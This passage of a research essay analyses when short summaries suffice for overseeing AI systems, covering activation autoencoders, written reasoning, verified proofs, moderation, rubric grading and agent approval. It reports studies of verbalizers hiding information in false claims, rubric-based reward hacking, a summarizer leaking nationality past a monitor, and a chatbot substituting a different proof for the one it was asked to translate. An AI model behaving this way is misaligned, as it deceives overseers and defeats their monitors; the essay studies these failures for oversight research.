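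Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the two abilities separately on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones that differed in one or two claims. Another model had to pick the true account using only the autoencoder's text. Scores measured the share of the possible improvement over a reader given shuffled texts, so that guessing from the wording of the accounts earned no credit. The reader scored about 12% for Qwen and 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% for a reader of the conversation itself. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, readers using the Qwen autoencoder scored 58–74%. The text therefore often identified the conversation but conveyed few of its details.

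Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions show that a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer, which a reader can't settle from the conversation alone. The models answered multiple-choice questions with the hint and again without it, to establish whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and their readers recovered little. This closely resembles the example with h₂, because the activation contained information about the cause of the decision and the text left most of it out.

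Bazzani and Mossing also found that their changes to the autoencoder didn't improve its score on a similar test. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against that explanation, but he used different models and questions, so both findings could be right.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that models had shown without any planted hint. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an autoencoder's descriptions, or with either of two other tools for reading activations,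 than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations can be more useful than the text the model read. This is a demanding comparison because the model computes its activations from that text, so an ideal reader who knew the model's weights could work them out and would learn nothing from a description. Weaker readers can still benefit. When Qwen3-8B judged a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, it usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the documents themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone. Some of Qwen's gain may have come from the verbalizer, the model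 that wrote the descriptions, because it had first learned from summaries written by a stronger Claude model.

### What the words can hide

A text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle hold about 8,300 bits, and its plain meaning may use only a small part of that capacity. In the approval example, a verbalizer could write "deletes data and has no backup" when the unnamed pattern H is absent, and "has no backup and deletes data" when it is present. A person would read the same two facts either way, but the reconstructor could learn to recover H from the order, which is the same kind of leakage that occurs with concept scores.

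Fraser-Taliente's team looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the autoencoders probably didn't rely much on word order or exact wording. But in some early runs that skipped the initial training on summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved.

Paraphrasing can't detect a code that uses false statements, because a paraphrase keeps those too. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in an artificial setting where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer made false claims that its own reconstructor used to rebuild the activation. Reconstructors not trained with that verbalizer relied on these claims much less, although they still used the true ones. Denamganaï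 ran a similar check on the two released autoencoders and found signs of a private convention in Gemma's but not in Qwen's.

Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "rewarded" and "penalized" everywhere, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing. Every reconstruction is as good as before, but anyone who reads the text as ordinary English will mistake rewarded for penalized and vice versa.

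A text can also include false claims that don't affect the reconstruction. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released autoencoder, one at a time, and found that only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The 2% is a lower bound, because the method often misses claims that do matter. Paraphrased descriptions still worked well, while descriptions without their content words did not, so the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on the general topic. An overseer who wants to know whether a backup exists could therefore get the wrong answer from a text with a high score.

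### Asking instead of reading

A verbalizer has no information about which fact the overseer needs. As in the INDEX problem, the message can be much shorter if the overseer can ask for that fact. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a model to answer questions about activations. In a typical example, they told a language model to act like a pirate, asked it the colour of the sky and recorded its activations. A copy of the model, the *decoder*, received the activations with a question such as "How will the assistant speak?" and learned to answer "Like a pirate". They often withheld the instruction's activations from the decoder so that it couldn't just read off the word "pirate". The training set contained 16,732 examples.

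The decoder then used the activations on the user's messages to identify personas that were not in its training data. It was right 10.8 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which could also read the model's replies. On factual questions about a subject, such as the currency of "the World Cup winner Italy", it beat linear probes by 32.2 points on average.

The decoder's training could explain why the second result seems to contradict the smaller experiment, where probes beat the text. The decoder is a language model that has learned about countries and currencies. If it recognises Italy in the activation, it can supply "euro" itself, whereas a linear probe can use only what the activation already contains in a simple form. A correct answer from the decoder therefore doesn't establish that the original model was representing the currency. Similarly, a verbalizer could recognise a sum in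 the activation and solve it while writing the description.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends LatentQA to a wider range of tasks and calls its decoders *activation oracles*. They could recover facts and harmful tendencies that researchers had trained into a model, even when the input didn't mention them. This is better evidence that the oracles read the activations, because a decoder made from the original model probably lacks those facts. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that, on questions about topics that Chinese models censor, the answers came mostly from information already in the oracle.

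A question also gives the oracle a cue. If the overseer asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, "yes" may be a plausible guess, so an unprompted mention is stronger evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the autoencoder's text referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

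### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write their reasoning before they answer, or explain the answer afterwards. An overseer can treat this text as a summary of the decision too. Unlike an autoencoder's description, reasoning written before the answer can influence that answer, because the model reads its own text as it continues. But the model may also use information that the text doesn't mention.

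Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations reveal about a model's decisions. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and situations, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case in which one or two details had changed, first knowing only its original answer and then with its explanation as well. The score is the share of the remaining errors that the explanation removes:

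(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

It ranged from 11% to 37%. Using the models' reasoning instead of their explanations to the user led to the same conclusion. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model itself.

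These explanations are still far from sufficient, and 5–15% of them misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The first decision and its explanation looked reasonable on their own, and only the second case showed that the stated principle had not determined the choice.

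## Which oversight tasks could be run on a short summary

A form with two entries can omit what a decision depends on just as easily as a fluent explanation can. How much that matters varies from task to task, and five questions help to tell the tasks apart:

1. Did people define the target in terms they can check?
2. Are the overseer's costs fixed?
3. Can someone establish the named facts without trusting the model under review?
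4. Is the signal missing from the summary small in the worst case as well as on average?
5. Does anyone gain by exploiting what the summary omits?

If a summary is predictively sufficient, the overseer doesn't need to ask whether the relative importance of different errors might change or whether someone could gain from what the summary omits. The summary remains adequate however the errors are weighed, and the omitted details wouldn't change the decision.

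| Task | Target in checkable terms | Costs fixed | Facts known without trusting the model | Missing signal small in the worst case | Someone gains from omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a machine-checked proof | Yes | No need | Yes | Yes | Only if the statement is wrong |
| Classifying content under a written policy | Mostly | Usually | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Grading answers by a rubric | Partly | Yes, by the weights | Partly | No | Yes, in training |
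| Approving an agent's actions | Partly | No | Often | Unknown | Possibly |
| Judging novel research | Only correctness | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Judging whether a model is deceptive | No | No | No | Unknown | Yes |

### Proofs that a machine checks

In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers for any n above 2. Its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step, but the theorem's statement fits on one line.

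Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore almost all of this. She needs to know only that the statement is the right one, that the proof assumes nothing unusual, and that the checker accepted it. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

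Here X is the 13 million lines of the proof, Y is whether the theorem is true, and T is the statement together with the checker's verdict. If the checker is sound and accepts the proof, the theorem is true, so I(Y; X | T) = 0. Reading the whole proof wouldn't change an overseer's decision, however bad each kind of mistake would be. This holds for every proof the checker accepts, not just on average, regardless of who wrote it or why. The summary can be this short because a program the overseer has reason to trust has checked every line.

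Programs can have proofs too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Many libraries come with a *fuzz test*, a short program that calls the library with random input to see whether it crashes. Software turns each test into a theorem that, for every input below 64 megabytes, the test ends normally, without invalid memory access or a failed internal check. Claude then writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a proof checker called Rocq accepts or rejects it. The project covered 239 such tests and found hundreds of bugs.

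Nobody has to review the proofs, but the overseer still needs the test and theorem to express what she wants, the formal model to match the real processor and operating system, and the checker to work. Claude could also patch a library when it found a real bug, and a patch could prevent crashes by making the library do less, or nothing at all. The developers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every patch.

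Even the part that people must trust can be long. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents about 6.5 million lines of proofs of security properties for the code behind the Signal messenger. The proofs rest on 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions, which are 250 times shorter than the proofs but still a lot to read carefully.

### When the statement is wrong

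A proof establishes exactly what its statement expresses, which may not be what the overseer wanted. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order but not to contain the same items as the input, so a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

Lim and colleagues describe a subtler case, a small library with functions to open a stream of data, read from it and close it. The library's fuzz test reads once and provably never crashes. But the library has a bug that appears only on a second read. If a stream holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. So the proof is enough to conclude that the test never crashes, but not that the library is safe to use. Lim's team therefore built tests that cover every permitted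 order of calls for 29 libraries. Proofs about these tests are harder because they must deal with arbitrarily long sequences of calls.

How often statements go wrong depends on the task and on who measures it. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found that its system's specifications matched the intended meaning for 97.4% of a set of benchmark programming problems. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that stronger models wrote more specifications that the checking software accepted, without a matching gain in faithfulness. Passing verification doesn't show that a specification is faithful. Amster and colleagues collected 182 pairs of English requirements and program specifications that didn't match, and all 182 passed verification.

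In their own tool, one model translates the formal statement into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares that translation with the English requirement. The tool's score, the average of the share of good statements accepted and the share of bad ones caught, was 88–93% across four formal languages, compared with 80–84% for a single model that saw both the requirement and the formal statement and was asked whether they agreed. Showing the second model the formal statement as well lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, another case in which a real judge did better with less information. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that only the user can decide whether a specification is right.

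Choosing a property that can be stated briefly makes oversight easier. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a verified engine for running JavaScript. Its theorem covers memory safety, the property an attacker needs to break, and so needs no formal definition of JavaScript. It doesn't cover whether the engine runs JavaScript correctly or ever finishes. An overseer who knows this can decide whether memory safety is enough for her purpose.

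### Content under a written policy

A platform that checks whether a post breaks its rules is applying criteria that people wrote down. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) treats moderation as estimating the probability that content violates a given policy, with a true-or-false answer for each named rule. If the policy states exactly when a post is forbidden, its conditions are complete for deciding whether the post breaks the policy, just as the 27 conditions of a Sudoku board are complete for deciding whether the board is valid. The policy's conditions may still leave out much of what is needed to predict whether the post will hurt someone.

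*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) notes that the same post can be allowed on one platform and forbidden on another because their policies differ. A list of facts about the post can serve both platforms only if it includes every fact that either policy uses.

A summary can fail by leaving out one fact, such as whether a slur is being reclaimed. Members of an insulted group sometimes use a slur among themselves in a friendly or defiant way, which linguists call reclaiming it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether moderation models recognise this. WildGuard labelled almost no text as reclaimed and was right 37% of the time, though the test was harsh because the model was built to flag harmful requests and the texts weren't requests. But Llama Guard 3, another moderation model, put reclaimed and hostile uses in largely the same policy categories, so anyone who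 decides from the category has to treat both alike. Some systems identified reclaimed uses reasonably well on average but still tended to treat them as hateful. As with the knee grade and Black patients' pain, the omission mostly harms one group, and average accuracy doesn't show that harm.

The missing fact is often outside the post. A moderator may need to know who wrote it, and some systems supply the account's description and recent posts. People can check such facts, but less reliably than they can check the post's wording.

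Platforms can also decide by precedent. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a system that compares each new post with decided cases. Its results depend on the accuracy, balance, currency and coverage of its case library, so a long library has to contain much of what a short rule would have to state. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) instead has models give a reason for each decision by quoting the exact policy text behind it, which gives a user something to dispute. But the model picks the quotation after it has decided, so the quoted rule may not be what determined the decision.

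A short summary suits this task well when the question is whether a post breaks a written rule, and when someone measures the errors separately for the groups most likely to be affected by them.

### Rubrics for grading answers

A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, such as "recommends seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days". A language model grades an answer by judging each criterion as met or not, and the score is

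score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes the list of verdicts as an interpretable intermediate variable, which the middle layer of a concept bottleneck model is also meant to be. Developers use such scores to compare models and to train them by rewarding answers that score well.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what training does to this summary. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers for comparison but were not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the grader had newly counted as met were rejected by all three comparison models.

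| Grader used in training | Agreement with the comparison models before training | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some wrong credits are expected, since a criterion whose verdict has just changed is more likely to be borderline. The rise is worrying because training increasingly favoured answers on which the weak grader erred, so its errors were not fixed noise. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

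About 36% of the wrong credits went to answers that met only some parts of a criterion, which suggests that each entry should contain one fact. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found that splitting broad criteria into finer ones and removing duplicates made judges more accurate and the resulting rewards better for training.

A strong grader doesn't help with facts the rubric doesn't cover. Judges who had the rubric preferred a model trained with the strong grader to the original model, but judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria reward the presence of something, so an extra false sentence doesn't necessarily lower the score.

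*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in clinical consultation, where the trained model wrote four times as much as the untrained one. When judging without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs and another in nearly all. But both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, and they disagreed about science. So training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse, and the criteria matter a great deal.

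Breaking a score into parts can show which aspects of quality got worse when the total alone would not. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some parts fell while the total rose, because training favoured the aspects that many criteria covered. Results were more stable when answers competed on each aspect separately, and answers were generally better when people's or models' overall preferences were used to find aspects the rubric lacked.

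*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey that favours rubrics over single scores, cites a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria there is some true goal that the criteria miss completely. The proof applies to rubrics as much as to single scores, but it shows only that such a goal exists, and the goal may be one that nobody has. The proof is a reason to check a rubric against overall judgements occasionally, but the medical results are a much stronger reason.

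### When the overseen system adapts

The approval example shows why training can turn a small loss into a large one. Suppose refusals are expensive, with c = 0.6. An overseer who reads only D and B puts the probability of harm at 0.50 for deletions without a backup, and approves them all. The right decision is to refuse those with the pattern H, whose probability of harm is 0.70. They make up an eighth of all cases, so the regret is

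⅛ · (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.0125

Suppose the agent's requests change until all of them are deletions without a backup and with the pattern. The form looks the same as it did for many earlier requests, so the overseer keeps approving. The regret rises to 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.1 per request, eight times as much as before. This can happen without any plan by the agent. If training rewards approved actions, it may shift the mix of requests this way, just as training on a rubric shifted the mix of answers.

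An exactly decision-sufficient summary doesn't have this weakness, because its rule picks a best action for each input, however often that input occurs. At c = 0.2, if an agent requests only deletions without a backup, the overseer refuses every request. Her expected loss rises from 0.085 to 0.2, but the full transcript would not have lowered it, so her regret is still zero. With an approximate summary, regret can rise as far as its value in the worst single case. An overseer who expects the agent to adapt should therefore limit regret in that case as well as on average.

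Keeping a record of outcomes helps, because at c = 0.6 an overseer who sees harm follow 70% of the approved deletions instead of 50% will eventually start to refuse. But a test at the 5% level needs about 37 such deletions to detect the change with 80% power, and by then her regret totals 3.7, almost as much as four harmful actions. Even if she always knew the current rate of harm, her regret could still reach 0.075 per request. This maximum occurs when three quarters of the deletions without a backup have the pattern, because approving and refusing then look equally good to her.

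Even an exactly sufficient summary can stop being sufficient when the world changes. Suppose the agent starts to publish customer records, which it never did when the form was designed. The entry for "deletes data" is correctly "no", so the overseer estimates a 2% chance of harm from the old cases and approves. If the true chance is 50%, her regret at c = 0.2 is 0.3 for each such action. She needs a new entry because she can't distinguish these actions from harmless ones with any rule based on the old entries.

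A change in how the facts relate to harm can be easier to fix. If the hosting company moves all backups into the volumes they are meant to protect, a deletion "with a backup" may become as dangerous as one without. The old entries are still enough at c = 0.2, but the overseer has to find out about the move and change the rule to refuse every deletion.

### Approving an agent's actions

For real agents, people have put only part of the target into words. Some harms are easy to state, such as deleting data that nobody can restore, spending more than a set amount or sending files outside the company, but nobody has a complete list. The downsides of refusal also vary between users and from day to day, so a single combined entry is likely to be too coarse.

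An overseer can often establish the facts independently, from the hosting company's list of backups or the operating system's list of the files a command would remove. It should prefer these sources to the agent's own account, even if every sentence in that account is true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses an experiment in which a model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The artificial data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, and the decisions still followed nationality. A form with two entries filled in from outside records leaves much less room for this kind of leakage than free text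 does.

Because the missing signal is unknown, a short form is more useful for choosing which transcripts to read than for deciding every case. At c = 0.4, an overseer could decide most requests from D and B and read the transcript only for deletions without a backup, which are a quarter of the cases. If she judged those transcripts perfectly, she would remove the whole regret of 0.0125. Each transcript she read would then reduce regret by 0.05 on average, an eighth of the loss from a refusal.

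### Judging novel research

Whether a short summary is enough to oversee research depends on the part of the research. For a theorem with an agreed statement, a proof checker can now determine whether the proof is correct, which used to take experts months. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took him a year to repair.

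But mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods and reuse intermediate results, and the checker's verdict on the main theorem doesn't cover those. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One intermediate result in the written version controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean version needs m + 5 and is proved differently. The theorem is proved either way, but someone who wants to use the stronger intermediate result can't rely on the Lean check.

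In a simpler test, Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a wrong factorisation of a cubic polynomial and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. The chatbot instead returned a correct proof with the right factors. The summary "Lean accepted it" was therefore true even though the argument it was meant to verify was false.

Judging whether a result is important, surprising or worth building on is harder still. Researchers have no agreed definition of these qualities, they value them differently, and a new result may be good in a way that no earlier list of criteria mentions. A form could cover the routine parts of a review, such as whether the data are available and whether someone else can rerun the code, but a reader can't tell from those entries alone whether the research is good.

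### Judging whether a model is deceptive

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. The definition is in plain English, but people can't tell from a transcript whether it applies, because it refers to a model's beliefs and goals.

Animal behaviour shows why it can be hard to identify an intent to mislead. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. To tell which, an observer would have to see what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, the facts that matter about a model include what it would do in situations that never occurred in the transcript, and a summary of that transcript alone can't include those facts.

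Other cases remain ambiguous even with more evidence. Researchers often get models to deceive by placing them in a fictional scenario, but a model that plays a liar on request may not intend to mislead anyone. A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may still be honest.

Detecting strategic deception raises a problem that the other tasks don't. Smith and colleagues argue that clear examples of such deception are missing, so nobody can check whether a detector works, regardless of whether it reads named facts or activations. They think written reasoning is a sound source of labels for 2025 models, but doubt that it always will be. A deceptive model would also benefit from whatever the summary leaves out.

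Short summaries work better for narrower questions, such as whether a model reported that a test passed when the log shows that it failed, or whether its answer changes when the user states an opinion. People can agree on the answers to these questions. A good record on both is some evidence that the model is honest, but it falls well short of showing that the model isn't deceptive.

### Whether to require short summaries despite some loss

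The best argument for a requirement is that regret compares the summary with an ideal reader, and no such reader is available. The people who read raw commands in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous ones. A network may do better, but it also makes mistakes. At c = 0.4, the limit is the same for a network that detects the pattern H as for people who record it by hand. If the network is right less than 75% of the time, an overseer would do better using the two facts alone than acting on its reading. Without labelled cases, she may be unable to tell how accurate it is. With a form, a dispute over a refused action may also reveal which fact is missing.

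The best argument against running oversight on a short summary is that the people who bear the loss are often not the ones who benefit from the transparency. Patients whose pain the standard grade misses gain little from a grade that doctors can explain. A system trained on a fixed list can also score higher while its answers get worse, as the medical rubrics show. Finally, a summary can look more complete than it is. Lim and colleagues fear that a "verified" label on a library will reassure people about uses that the theorem does not cover.

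The objection about adaptation seems stronger to me when an agent learns from approvals, and the argument about imperfect readers seems stronger when it doesn't.

The overseer could also combine the two. At c = 0.6, she could decide from D and B but use a network that detects H with 90% accuracy to choose which deletions without a backup to read in full. She would read one transcript in eight and, if she judged those correctly, her regret would fall from 0.0125 to 0.00125. If every request then became a deletion with the pattern and no backup, her regret would be 0.01 per request instead of 0.1. The network would also flag nine requests in ten, which she would almost certainly notice.
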